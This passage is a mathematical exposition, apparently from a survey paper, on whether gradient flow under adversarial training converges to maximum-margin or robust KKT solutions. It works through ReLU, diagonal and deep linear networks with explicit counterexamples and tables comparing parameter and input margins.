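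Homogeneity holds because this minimum scales as a^L, as noted earlier for the robust problem.

For the Lipschitz condition, suppose that near a given θ the output at every point of the ball changes by at most K per unit change in the parameters. Feedforward ReLU networks satisfy this because the ball is bounded. Take two nearby parameter vectors θ₁ and θ₂, and let δ₂ be a worst perturbation for θ₂. Then

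mᵢ(θ₁) ≤ yᵢ f(θ₁; xᵢ + δ₂) ≤ mᵢ(θ₂) + K‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

Swapping θ₁ and θ₂ gives the opposite bound. The worst perturbation may jump from one side of the ball to the other as θ changes, but both perturbations give the same output at the jump, so mᵢ remains continuous.

The chain rule follows from definability. A number v equals mᵢ(θ) if some δ in the ball gives the signed output v and none gives a smaller one. The set of pairs (θ, v) that meet the first condition is a projection, and the set that meet the second is the complement of a projection. An o-minimal structure is closed under both operations, so mᵢ is definable if f is definable as a function of parameters and input together. Lyu and Li cite a theorem of Davis and colleagues that gives the chain rule for such functions.

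The rest of the proof carries over line by line. Suppose the robust loss is below 1 at some time. Then every mᵢ is positive, so the network labels every point of every ball correctly. From that time on, the smoothed robust margin log(1/Σᵢ e^(−mᵢ))/‖θ‖^L never decreases, the robust loss tends to zero and the norm tends to infinity. Every limit point of θ/‖θ‖ lies in the direction of a KKT point of the robust problem. Since each mᵢ is definable, Ji and Telgarsky's argument also applies, so θ/‖θ‖ converges to a single limit.

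For the logistic loss, the threshold is log 2, and the numerator of the smoothed margin becomes ℓ⁻¹ of the total loss, as in Lyu and Li's general version. The argument needs more care with several classes and the cross-entropy loss, because the perturbation that maximizes the loss need not minimize the margin. Lyu and Li define the multiclass margin as the true label's score minus the highest other score, whereas cross-entropy depends on all the scores.

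The starting assumption is much harder to meet than in ordinary training. Lyu and Li cite results on wide networks fitting their training data, but those results cover only the examples, not the balls around them.

The derivation also covers only gradient flow. Lyu and Li's version for finite steps requires smooth outputs, but a worst-case output generally has kinks where different perturbations are equally bad, even if the network's activation function is smooth.

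### A training set made of whole balls

The KKT conditions of the robust problem need the Clarke subdifferential of mᵢ. If a single perturbation δ is worst for example i, and f is smooth there, the gradient of mᵢ is yᵢ times the parameter gradient of f at xᵢ + δ. If several perturbations tie, the subdifferential consists of weighted averages of their gradients. Let δᵢⱼ be the worst perturbations of example i that enter such an average, and let hᵢⱼ be the gradient of f with respect to θ at the input xᵢ + δᵢⱼ. Then θ is a KKT point of the robust problem if there are multipliers μᵢⱼ such that

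- feasibility: yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ + δ) ≥ 1 for every i and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε;
- stationarity: θ = Σᵢ Σⱼ μᵢⱼ yᵢ hᵢⱼ;
- nonnegative multipliers: μᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every i and j;
- complementary slackness: μᵢⱼ (yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ + δᵢⱼ) − 1) = 0 for every i and j.

At a kink of a ReLU network, hᵢⱼ may be a limit of gradients at nearby parameters and inputs.

These are the KKT conditions of the standard problem for a training set that contains every point of every ball, with the label of the ball's center. Although this set is infinite, the sum is finite, because by Carathéodory's theorem at most as many points as the network has parameters need a positive multiplier. Because the robust loss includes only the worst point of each ball, the smoothed margin also stays within (log n)/‖θ‖^L of the robust parameter margin, where n is the number of original examples.

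Feng and Paudice use this description for linear classifiers, where the extended set consists of cubes because they study ℓ∞ perturbations. One of their datasets has two examples, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1. The perturbation radius is 1/4, and the classifier is w·x with no bias.

Without perturbations, the direction with the largest margin is (2, 1)/√5, which points from the origin to the nearer example. With perturbations, each example becomes a square. The point nearest to the origin in either square is (1/4, 0), a corner of the first square, and the best direction turns by about 27 degrees to (1, 0). The solution of the robust problem is w = (4, 0), which is 16 times that corner. This w gives an output of exactly 1 along the left edge of each square, so infinitely many constraints are tight. Only the corner (1/4, 0) has a positive multiplier, because a positive multiplier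 on any other tight point would make the second coordinate of w positive.

Feng and Paudice prove that if the data are robustly linearly separable, gradient descent from w = 0 on the robust logistic loss converges to the robust maximum-margin direction for any constant step size. The distance to the limit shrinks at least as fast as a constant times (log log t)/log t, and they show that this dataset attains that rate.

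Convergence is slow here because the unwanted coordinate w₂ keeps growing along with w₁. For positive w₁ and w₂, the worst corners are (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), with outputs w₁/4 and (w₁ + w₂)/4. Only the second corner makes w₂ grow, and its loss weight is e^(−w₂/4) times that of the first. So w₂ grows at about e^(−w₂/4) times the rate of w₁, which gives w₂ ≈ 4 log(w₁/4). Since w₁ grows like 4 log t, the ratio w₂/w₁ is about (log log t)/log t. At t = 1,000,000 the ratio is still about 0.19, which puts the direction of w about 11 degrees from its limit.

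### Approximate attacks

As shown above, FGM, FGSM and PGD give homogeneous perturbed outputs pᵢ, but the proof also needs other properties. The perturbation can jump when θ changes, which can make the perturbed output jump too.

The network [w₁x + b₁]₊ − [w₂x + b₂]₊ shows this. Let w₁ = 2, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.5, and take an example at x = 0 with label +1 and a perturbation radius of 0.4. FGM moves the input in the direction that locally decreases the output at x = 0.

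| w₂ | Slope of f at x = 0 | Input after FGM | Output after FGM | Smallest output in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 0.01 | −0.4 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2.01 | −0.01 | 0.4 | 0.496 | 0.200 |

A change of 0.02 in one weight more than doubles the output on the adversarial example, although the true worst case does not change. No Lipschitz bound can hold at w₂ = 2. The second row also shows how far the margin on adversarial examples can exceed the robust parameter margin. An approximate attack picks a point in the same ball but can miss the worst one, so pᵢ is always at least mᵢ, and a network can satisfy every constraint pᵢ ≥ 1 while violating the constraints of the robust problem.

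A further difficulty arises even when the perturbation moves smoothly. Training treats the perturbed examples as fixed data when it differentiates the loss with respect to θ. Feng and Paudice hold adversarial examples fixed in the same way when they measure the curvature of the loss, and they describe differentiating through the construction of the examples as computationally prohibitive. Gradient flow with fixed perturbations has the velocity

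θ′ = Σᵢ e^(−pᵢ) yᵢ hᵢ,

where hᵢ is the parameter gradient at the perturbed example. This need not be the direction of steepest descent for Σᵢ e^(−pᵢ), because δᵢ also depends on θ. Along the path, the perturbed output changes at the rate

pᵢ′ = yᵢ hᵢ·θ′ + yᵢ kᵢ·δᵢ′,

where kᵢ is the input gradient at the perturbed example and δᵢ′ is the velocity of the perturbation. Ordinary training has only the first term.

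For an exact attack, the extra term is zero. If the worst perturbation lies inside the ball, then kᵢ = 0, since otherwise a small move would lower the signed output. If it lies on the surface of a Euclidean ball, yᵢkᵢ points toward the center while δᵢ′ runs along the surface, so their inner product is zero. Danskin's theorem makes this precise and also handles ties. But FGM takes its direction from the gradient at the clean input. The gradient at the perturbed input generally points in a different direction, so its inner product with δᵢ′ is generally not zero.

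How much of the proof survives? The growth of the norm does. With δᵢ held fixed, f is homogeneous in θ, so Euler's identity gives θ·hᵢ = L f(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ), and r r′ = L Σᵢ e^(−pᵢ) pᵢ as before, where r = ‖θ‖. The rate at which the loss falls is different. In ordinary training it was (r′)² + τ², where τ is the speed perpendicular to θ. Here it is

(r′)² + τ² + E, with E = Σᵢ e^(−pᵢ) yᵢ kᵢ·δᵢ′.

When the perturbations move in a direction that lowers the signed outputs, E is negative and the smoothed margin may fall. The proof would still work if E were always small compared with τ². Scale invariance helps a little, because growth in ‖θ‖ alone does not move the perturbation. But when the parameters turn at speed τ, the perturbation generally moves at a speed proportional to τ, so E is also proportional to τ. As the turning slows, E can exceed τ² in size, so the bound fails where the proof relies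 on it most.

FGSM and ℓ∞-PGD behave differently because their steps take only a few discrete values in each coordinate. The perturbation therefore normally stays constant until the sign of some gradient coordinate flips. Between flips, E is zero and training is the same as ordinary training on a fixed set of perturbed examples. If the flips eventually stop and the loss on that fixed set is below 1, Lyu and Li's theorem applies directly. If the flips never stop, each one can abruptly reduce the margin.

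Scale invariance alone therefore cannot complete the proof. Lyu and Zhu state their theorem in the abstract without giving a condition on how the perturbation varies with θ, so the abstract doesn't show how they handle these two difficulties. However, one can prove a weaker statement that avoids both.

Suppose that θ/‖θ‖ converges, that every perturbed example has a positive signed output in the limiting direction, and that the perturbations and gradients vary continuously near that direction. The norm again grows to infinity by Euler's identity. Each perturbation depends only on the direction of θ, so it converges to a limit δᵢ*, and the direction of each nonzero hᵢ converges too. The parameters equal their starting value plus a positively weighted sum of the vectors yᵢhᵢ accumulated over training. The starting value is negligible late in training, so θ is close to a nonnegative combination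 of the limiting gradients. As in ordinary training, examples with signed outputs above the minimum drop out of this combination. The limiting direction is therefore the direction of a KKT point of the standard problem on the n examples xᵢ + δᵢ*.

This argument assumes that the direction converges, whereas the result for ordinary training proves it. Its KKT conditions also treat the final perturbations as fixed data, so they constrain the network at only n points, one per ball. If the attack is approximate, the same balls may contain points with a smaller margin.

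### The two-neuron network under adversarial training

The two-neuron network with training points −1 and 1 shows what the robust problem changes. Let ε be below 1 and write d = 1 − ε. The positive example becomes the interval from d to 2 − d, and the negative example becomes its mirror image. The candidate solution is

w₁ = 1/(2d), b₁ = 1/2, w₂ = −1/(2d), b₂ = 1/2.

At x = d the first neuron gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the output is 1. The output increases to the right of d, so d is the worst point in the positive interval, and the constraint is tight at d. By symmetry, −d is the worst point in the negative interval.

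Stationarity requires more care than it did without perturbations. At x = d the gradient with respect to (w₁, b₁) is (d, 1), but (w₁, b₁) is proportional to (1, d), and these point in different directions unless d = 1. The negative example must therefore contribute as well. The first neuron is exactly at its kink at x = −d, where the subdifferential permits any slope s between 0 and 1, and the signed gradient is s(d, −1). With the same multiplier λ on both examples, the conditions are

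λ(1 + s)d = 1/(2d) and λ(1 − s) = 1/2.

Their solution is λ = (1 + 1/d²)/4 and s = (1 − d²)/(1 + d²), and this s is an allowed slope for every ε below 1. The second neuron's conditions are the mirror image. For ε = 0.5, the KKT point is (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (1, 0.5, −1, 0.5), with λ = 1.25 and s = 0.6. The first neuron's conditions hold because 1.25 · (0.5, 1) + 0.75 · (0.5, −1) = (1, 0.5).

There is no other KKT point. At any feasible θ, the first neuron is active on the whole positive interval, because the output could not reach 1 there otherwise. Each constraint for a positive point x is then w₁x + b₁ − [w₂x + b₂]₊ ≥ 1, where the left side is a linear function minus a convex one. The constraints for negative points have the same form. The feasible set is therefore convex, and in a convex problem every KKT point is a global minimum. Since ½‖θ‖² is strictly convex, this minimum is unique.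 Gradient flow with an exact attack therefore converges in direction to it if the robust loss falls below 1.

In this network the approximate attacks are exact if w₁ starts positive and w₂ starts negative. Training on either example then never decreases w₁ or increases w₂, so the signs never change. The output never decreases as x increases, and once the network is correct on both intervals, FGM and FGSM move each example to the worst point in one step. PGD also reaches it if its steps are long enough to cover the distance.

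One can solve the flow by hand for ε = 0.5 from (2, 0, −2, 0). At first each neuron is active at only one of the two worst points, and b₁ grows twice as fast as w₁. At time 9.3, w₁ = 2.67 and b₁ = 1.33, which puts the first neuron's kink at x = −0.5. If b₁ grew further relative to w₁, the neuron would become active at that point and lower the signed output on the negative example, which would push b₁ back. The kink therefore stays there, and w₁ and b₁ grow in the fixed ratio 2 to 1, as at the KKT point. Gradient descent with small steps would instead move the kink back and forth across x = −0.5, with the first neuron active at that point in about 60 percent of the steps, matching s = 0.6.

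From the same starting point, ordinary training approaches its own limiting direction much more slowly. The ratio b₁/w₁ should tend to 1 but is only 0.76 at time 1,000,000.

The next table compares the solution of the robust problem with that of the standard problem, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

| ε | First neuron (w₁, b₁) of the robust solution | Robust parameter margin, robust solution | Robust parameter margin, standard solution | Parameter margin, robust solution |
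|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | (0.667, 0.5) | 0.849 | 0.75 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.632 | 0.5 | 0.949 |
| 0.75 | (2, 0.5) | 0.343 | 0.25 | 0.857 |

At ε = 0.5, solving the robust problem raises the robust parameter margin by 26 percent and lowers the ordinary parameter margin by 5 percent. For every ε in the table, both networks output positive values for x > 0 and negative values for x < 0, so the decision boundary does not move. Both input margins equal 1 in each network.

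## Is the KKT point a maximum of the robust margin?

In the two-neuron network, the KKT point of the robust problem is the global minimum because fixing the output weights makes the feasible set convex. When training adjusts every layer, a KKT point can have a much smaller margin than the best network.

### Four meanings of margin maximization

The statement that training maximizes the margin can mean any of the following:

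- The limit is a KKT point, so it meets the first-order conditions.
- It is a local optimum, so no feasible parameter vector close to it is shorter.
- It is a global optimum, so no feasible parameter vector anywhere is shorter. It then has the largest parameter margin, or the largest robust parameter margin in the case of the robust problem.
- The resulting classifier has the largest possible input margin.

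Every global optimum is a local optimum, and Lyu and Li showed that every local optimum is a KKT point. None of these conditions guarantees a large input margin. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that every KKT point is non-robust on certain datasets, so the global optimum is non-robust on those datasets too.

A small network shows the differences. In a diagonal network, each hidden neuron receives only one input coordinate. With two coordinates and no activation function, the output is

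f(θ; x) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂.

This is a linear classifier β·x with βⱼ = aⱼbⱼ. For a given β, the parameters with the smallest norm have |aⱼ| = |bⱼ|, so ½‖θ‖² = |β₁| + |β₂|. The table compares three classifiers that each output 1 on a single example, x = (1, 2) with label +1.

| β | ½‖θ‖² | Parameter margin | Input margin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | KKT point, not a local optimum |
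| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Global optimum |
| (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.833 | 2.236 | Largest input margin, not a KKT point |

The first classifier is not a local optimum because β = (1 − η, η/2) also gives an output of 1 and lowers ½‖θ‖² by η/2, however small η is. The first-order conditions do not rule out this point because a₂ and b₂ are both zero, so the gradient with respect to each is zero. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) uses this example to show that gradient flow can end at such a point. If training starts from a = b = (1, 0), the weight on the second coordinate stays zero.

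### Which architectures guarantee an optimum?

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro study gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss for networks without biases. The table gives their results for the standard problem. "Global" and "local" mean that the limit is guaranteed to be a global or local optimum once the loss has fallen below the threshold. "None" means that, for some dataset and starting point, the limit is not a local optimum.

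| Network | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Global, at any depth | None, proved for two layers |
| Two layers, some connections missing | None | None |
| The same, if every hidden neuron has nonzero incoming weights | Global | None |
| The same, if every hidden neuron has nonzero input on every example | Global | Local, not always global |
| Two layers with shared weights, even with nonzero inputs | None | None |
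| Three or more layers, some connections missing, even with nonzero inputs | None | None |

For fully connected linear networks, the guarantee comes from comparing the length of θ with that of the classifier it computes. Let β be the product of the L weight matrices. Its norm is at most the product of the layers' norms, so the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

‖θ‖² ≥ L ‖β‖^(2/L).

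Equality holds when the layers have equal norms, each layer has rank one, and the directions of adjacent layers line up. Gradient flow produces this arrangement in the limit. The difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers stays constant during training, so it becomes negligible as the norms grow. Ji and Telgarsky proved the alignment, and also that β converges to the maximum-margin direction. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi gave another proof of this convergence in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020). The limit therefore has the smallest possible ‖β‖ and the smallest parameter norm for that β.

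In a diagonal network with L layers, the corresponding minimum of ‖θ‖² is L Σⱼ |βⱼ|^(2/L). With three or more layers, the exponent is below 1, so spreading the same total weight over several coordinates gives a larger ‖θ‖² than putting it all on one. On the example (1, 1), equal starting weights keep the two coordinates equal throughout training, so β ends at (0.5, 0.5). With L = 3, this solution has ‖θ‖² = 3.78, whereas β = (1, 0) has ‖θ‖² = 3. This failure depends on exact symmetry, because a coordinate that starts slightly larger eventually dominates. The counterexample for shared weights, a convolutional filter applied to two patches of the input, also starts from a symmetric point.

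For ReLU networks, nonzero weights on every neuron do not guarantee that a KKT point is a maximum of the margin. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro place four examples with label +1 at (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0) and train one hidden neuron toward each. Each neuron then has its kink on two of the other examples, and rotating all four neurons slightly makes them overlap and allows shorter weights. The stronger condition in the table excludes kinks on training examples.

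A weaker guarantee covers every linear network in the table. When the other layers are fixed, the constraints are linear in any one layer's weights, so those weights are globally optimal, and any improvement must change at least two layers at once.

### A ReLU network that misses a local optimum

The counterexample for fully connected ReLU networks uses two hidden neurons,

f(θ; x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + v₂σ(w₂·x),

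and two examples, x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4), both with label +1. At the start, the first neuron is active on both examples and has a positive output weight, while the second neuron is active on neither.

The second neuron has zero gradient on both examples, so its parameters never change. The first neuron's vertical weight grows on both examples. Its horizontal weight shrinks toward zero, because if w₁ leans toward one example, the other has the smaller output and therefore more loss weight. As the norm goes to infinity, the second neuron's constant parameters and the first neuron's bounded horizontal weight vanish in comparison. The squared norms ‖w₁‖² and v₁² differ by a constant, so they become equal in the limit. Scaled to an output of 1, the limit is

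w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (0, 0), v₂ = 0, with ‖θ‖² = 8.

We check the KKT conditions with a multiplier of 2 on both examples. The gradient with respect to w₁ on each example is 2xᵢ, and the weighted sum is 2 · 2 · (x₁ + x₂) = (0, 2), which equals w₁. The gradient with respect to v₁ is 1/2 on each example, and the weighted sum is 2, which equals v₁. The second neuron's gradients are zero, and so are its parameters.

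Now take a small η > 0 and change the network to

w₁ = (η/2, 2 − 2η), v₁ = 2, w₂ = (−√(2η), 0), v₂ = √(2η).

On x₁ the first neuron still gives 1 and the second gives 0. On x₂ the first gives 1 − 2η and the second adds 2η. Both constraints hold, but the squared norm is now 8 − 4η + 17η²/4, which is below 8 for small η. The two networks become arbitrarily close as η goes to 0, so the KKT point is not a local optimum.

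A global optimum uses one neuron for each example, with wⱼ pointing toward xⱼ, and has a squared norm of 3.88. Its input margins are 1.03, compared with 0.25 at the KKT point. No network without biases can have larger input margins on these examples, because its output is 0 at the origin, which is 1.03 away from each example. The gap in parameter norm can be arbitrarily large. If the examples are (1, h) and (−1, h), the KKT point has ‖θ‖² = 2/h, which goes to infinity as h goes to zero, while the squared norm of the global optimum stays below 4.

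The same data also give a local optimum that is not global. If w₁ = w₂ = (0, √2) and v₁ = v₂ = √2, both neurons are active on both examples and ‖θ‖² is again 8. Every nearby network acts on the two examples as a linear classifier. Any linear classifier that meets both constraints needs ‖θ‖² ≥ 8, so no small change can reduce ‖θ‖² without violating a constraint.

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro point out that standard random initialization starts gradient flow in the bad configuration with constant probability. If each weight vector has a uniformly random direction and each output weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability is about 0.6 percent, counting either neuron as the active one. The example still holds under small changes to the data, but it has only two neurons, so it does not show how often wide networks end at such points. The other counterexamples in the paper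 rely on specific starting points.

### Do the counterexamples survive an attack?

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro prove their theorems only for the standard problem. The extensions below to the robust problem are arguments based on their examples, not published theorems.

One way to show that a KKT point need not be a global optimum is to let ε shrink to 0. Suppose that KKT points of the robust problem approach a suboptimal KKT point of the standard problem. Some feasible network for the standard problem then has a smaller parameter norm than this point, by a fixed amount, and for small ε a slight rescaling makes it feasible for the robust problem. The robust KKT points are therefore not global optima once ε is small enough. But this argument assumes that these robust KKT points exist, and it does not produce better networks arbitrarily close to them. Ruling out a local optimum at a fixed ε takes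 a direct calculation.

For the two-neuron ReLU example, the calculation works at every Euclidean radius ε below 1/4. Let h = 1/4 − ε. As long as the first neuron is active on both balls and the second is active on neither, the second neuron again stays fixed and the first turns toward the vertical. When the first neuron is vertical, the worst-case points are (1, h) and (−1, h). The limit is a KKT point of the robust problem with ‖θ‖² = 2/h.

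To improve it, set w₂ = (−√c, 0) and v₂ = √c for a small c > 0, which adds 2c to ‖θ‖². The second neuron now raises the output on the left ball, and tilting the first neuron slightly to the right shares the gain between the two balls. The worst output on each rises by about c/2. The first neuron can then shrink enough to lower ‖θ‖² by about c/h, which is at least 4c. The KKT point is therefore not a local optimum for any ε below 1/4, and the attack widens the gap to the best network:

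| ε | Robust parameter margin, KKT point | Robust parameter margin, global optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.258 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.233 |
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.208 |

Gradient flow reaches the bad point from an open set of starting points, so random initialization still leads to it with positive probability. FGM is an exact attack along these paths because the network is linear on each perturbation ball.

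The diagonal examples extend more simply to ℓ∞ attacks. Feng and Paudice show that for a linear classifier and a single example, an ℓ∞ attack affects the maximum margin in the same way as moving each coordinate of the example toward zero by ε, stopping at zero. For classifiers with positive weights, the robust problem on (1, 2) is therefore the standard problem on (1 − ε, 2 − ε). The second coordinate is still larger, so the KKT point that ignores it is still not a local optimum for any ε below 1. The example (1, 1) becomes (1 − ε, 1 − ε), which only changes the scale.

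The four-neuron ReLU example still works under a Euclidean attack with ε below 1, but the original improvement does not. Rotating the neurons opens a gap between them, and an attack of any radius can reach a point in the gap where the output is too low. Tilting the upper and lower neurons slightly to the right works instead. Together they raise the output throughout the ball around (1, 0), so the right-hand neuron can shrink. This shrinking reduces the parameter norm by a first-order amount, while the tilt increases it by only a second-order amount.

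Some positive results also carry over, including the result that KKT points of linear networks are global optima. In a two-layer linear network f(θ; x) = v·Wx, let z be the sum of the signed worst-case inputs, weighted by their multipliers. The stationarity conditions are W = vzᵀ and v = Wz, so the classifier is β = Wᵀv = ‖v‖² z. This makes β a nonnegative combination of signed worst-case inputs at which the constraints are tight, which is the KKT condition of the robust problem for a plain linear classifier. That problem is convex, so β is its global solution. The stationarity conditions also make the layers balanced and aligned, so θ is a global optimum of the network's robust problem. The same calculation works for linear networks of any depth.

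For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, a KKT point of the robust problem is a local optimum if no neuron has a kink anywhere in the training balls. Every nearby network is then linear on each ball, which makes the problem locally convex after a change of variables. This condition becomes harder to meet as ε grows, but it is not necessary. In the two-neuron network with fixed output weights, the kinks are on the worst perturbed examples, yet the KKT point is a global optimum.

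### Deep linear networks

Lyu and Zhu prove that for deep linear networks on linearly separable data, adversarial training with gradient descent makes the product of the weight matrices converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution for the unperturbed dataset.

With a Euclidean attack, this follows because the worst perturbation lowers every signed output by ε‖β‖₂. Dividing by ‖β‖₂ gives

robust margin of β = (ordinary margin of β) − ε.

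The attack reduces the margin of every direction by the same amount, so the best direction stays the same. In the limit, adversarial and ordinary training produce the same classifier if ε is smaller than the maximum margin of the data.

An ℓ∞ attack instead subtracts ε‖β‖₁. Among vectors of Euclidean length 1, the ℓ₁ norm is 1 for a vector along a coordinate axis and larger for every other vector. The attack therefore penalizes some directions more than others. This explains why the best direction turned in the earlier two-point example from Feng and Paudice, with (1/2, 1/4), (1/2, 1/2) and ε = 1/4:

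| Direction of β | Ordinary margin | Robust margin, ℓ₂ attack | Robust margin, ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.559 | 0.309 | 0.224 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Under the ℓ∞ attack, the best direction is (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε) for ε up to 1/4. As ε grows, it turns from (2, 1) to (1, 0), then stays at (1, 0) until the data stop being robustly separable at ε = 1/2. Lyu and Zhu do not name an attack norm for the deep linear result in their abstract, but this example shows that the result cannot hold for exact ℓ∞ attacks in general.

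### Diagonal linear networks

Tsilivis and colleagues consider another way to parameterize a linear classifier. Their diagonal network computes w·x with

wⱼ = u₊ⱼ² − u₋ⱼ²,

so it can represent every linear classifier. For a given w, the shortest parameters set one of u₊ⱼ and u₋ⱼ to zero in each coordinate, and then ½‖u‖² = ½‖w‖₁. Their Proposition 4.8 states that the robust problem for this network is equivalent to

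minimize ‖w‖₁ subject to yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δ) ≥ 1 for every i and every allowed δ.

A fully connected linear network instead minimizes ‖w‖₂ under the same constraints. Both networks represent the same classifiers, but minimizing the parameter norm minimizes a different norm of w in each. In a fully connected network, the smallest parameter norm that can represent w depends only on ‖w‖₂, while a diagonal network needs separate parameters for each coordinate. For convolutional linear networks, Vardi describes a bias toward classifiers with few nonzero frequencies.

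On the two examples above, the global optimum for a diagonal network has direction (1, 0) even without an attack. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁, which is the same for all classifiers of equal ℓ₁ norm, so it leaves this direction unchanged. Under a Euclidean attack, the optimal direction stays at (1, 0) up to ε = 1/4 and then turns, reaching about (2.9, 1) at ε = 0.4.

Tsilivis and colleagues generalize this comparison for plain linear classifiers. If the training algorithm favours a small norm ‖w‖ᵣ and the attack subtracts ε times another norm ‖w‖* from the margin, the robust solution minimizes ‖w‖ᵣ + λ‖w‖* under the ordinary constraints, where λ grows with ε. When the two norms are the same, the attack does not change the direction of w. The choice of algorithm can also determine the favoured norm. For example, coordinate descent, which updates only the coordinate with the largest gradient,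 leads a plain linear classifier to the minimum ℓ₁ norm solution without changing the parameterization.

Proposition 4.8 describes the global optimum, but Tsilivis and colleagues prove only that gradient flow converges to a KKT point. They expect that extending existing techniques can prove global optimality when the data are robustly separable. Such a result must exclude zero starting weights, because a coordinate with both parameters at zero never grows, as in the example (1, 2).

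If every parameter starts at a nonzero value, a short argument (again not a published theorem) gives global optimality for gradient flow with an exact attack, once the robust loss is below the threshold. Let G be the sum of the signed worst-case inputs, weighted by their loss weights and accumulated over training. The parameters are then

u₊ⱼ(t) = u₊ⱼ(0) e^(2Gⱼ) and u₋ⱼ(t) = u₋ⱼ(0) e^(−2Gⱼ).

Neither of the two parameters of wⱼ can exceed ‖u‖, so in the limit 2Gⱼ/log ‖u‖ lies between −1 and 1 for every coordinate. If wⱼ is nonzero in the limiting direction, one of its parameters grows in proportion to ‖u‖, and the ratio tends to the sign of wⱼ. As in ordinary training, examples whose constraints are not tight contribute nothing to G/log ‖u‖ in the limit. These three properties are the KKT conditions of the ℓ₁ problem, which is convex, so the limit is a global optimum.

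Training may take an extremely long time to approach this optimum. If the two-layer diagonal network trains on the example (1, 2) without an attack and starts from a = b = (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0), the second entry of a always equals 0.1 times the square of the first. The first entry therefore stays larger until both reach 10, even though the global optimum gives it no weight. At that point, the output is 300 and the exponential loss is e^(−300), or about 10⁻¹³⁰.

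## Why can the KKT points of ordinary training be far from robust?

Vardi and colleagues proved their result on non-robust KKT points for two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs are nearly orthogonal. All distances and perturbations in this section are Euclidean.

### A robust network for nearly orthogonal inputs

Suppose m training examples in d dimensions each have norm √d, as a vector does when its coordinates are about 1 in size. Two such inputs are at most 2√d apart, so if they have opposite labels, no classifier can keep both more than √d from its decision boundary.

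Suppose that the inner product of any two inputs is at most κd in absolute value, for some κ below 1. (Vardi and colleagues call this constant c, a letter that has another meaning in their main theorem.) They build a network with one hidden neuron per example:

vⱼ = yⱼ, wⱼ = 2xⱼ/((1 − κ)d), bⱼ = −(1 + κ)/(1 − κ).

Neuron j receives wⱼ·xⱼ + bⱼ = 1 on its own example and at most −1 on every other example, where it stays inactive. The network therefore outputs exactly yᵢ on each xᵢ. The norm of wⱼ is 2/((1 − κ)√d), so a perturbation of norm (1 − κ)√d/4 changes the value any neuron receives by at most 1/2. The active neuron stays active and the others stay inactive, so every input margin is larger than (1 − κ)√d/4.

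In high dimensions, the condition on inner products is easy to meet. If the inputs are uniformly random on the sphere and m grows no faster than a power of d, then with probability approaching 1 every inner product is below d/2, which gives input margins above √d/8.

### Exactly orthogonal inputs

The simplest case has m exactly orthogonal inputs, half with each label. Let P be the sum of the positive inputs and N the sum of the negative ones. Consider a network without biases that has one neuron per class:

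f(θ; x) = v σ(βP·x) − v σ(βN·x).

A positive example has P·x = d and N·x = 0, so the output on it is vβd. Setting this output to 1 gives vβ = 1/d. Requiring the absolute value of each neuron's outgoing weight to equal the norm of its incoming weight vector then gives v² = √(m/(2d)).

This is a KKT point of the standard problem, with the multiplier λ = √(2/(md)) on every example:

- All constraints are tight, so every multiplier may be positive.
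- On each positive example, the gradient with respect to the first neuron's incoming weights is v times the input. The weighted sum is λvP, and λv = β, so the sum equals the weights βP.
- On each negative example, the first neuron is at its kink, where the Clarke subdifferential allows the slope 0. These examples therefore contribute nothing.
- On each positive example, the gradient with respect to the first neuron's outgoing weight is βd. The weighted sum is λ(m/2)βd, which equals v.

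The second neuron's conditions are the mirror image.

Now perturb a positive example x in the direction of −(P − N), where P − N is the sum of all yᵢxᵢ. At x − t(P − N), the first neuron's contribution to the output has fallen from 1 to 1 − tm/2, and the second neuron's has gone from 0 to −tm/2. The output is 1 − tm, which reaches zero at t = 1/m. Since P − N has norm √(md), the perturbation has norm

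√(md)/m = √(d/m).

No shorter perturbation works, because the output changes by at most √(m/d) per unit of distance. The input margin is therefore exactly √(d/m). For negative examples, the same perturbation works with the opposite sign.

With d = 10,000 and m = 2,500, this distance is 2, while the inputs have norm 100. For the constructed robust network, the general bound approaches 25 as κ goes to 0. If the inputs are exactly orthogonal, the network's output stays correct up to a distance of 50.

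The perturbation is short because it moves only 0.04 along each of the 2,500 inputs. These movements are orthogonal, so their combined length is only √2,500 × 0.04 = 2, while their effects on the output add up in full. The robust network avoids this because only one neuron is active near any training example, so only movement in one direction changes the output.

To explain why maximizing the parameter margin favours the fragile design, Vardi and colleagues remove the biases from the robust network and halve its incoming weights. The next table also includes the network with one neuron per class. Each network's output has size 1 on every example, and ‖θ‖² is the smallest value obtainable by shifting weight between a neuron's incoming and outgoing parameters.

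| Network (d = 10,000, m = 2,500) | ‖θ‖² | Parameter margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, negative biases | 5,001 | 0.0002 | 50 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 50 | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| One neuron per class, no biases | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2 |

The negative biases keep each neuron safely inactive on other examples, but they account for nearly all of the robust network's parameter norm. Without them, every neuron is at its kink on all the other examples, so a tiny perturbation can activate hundreds of neurons at once.

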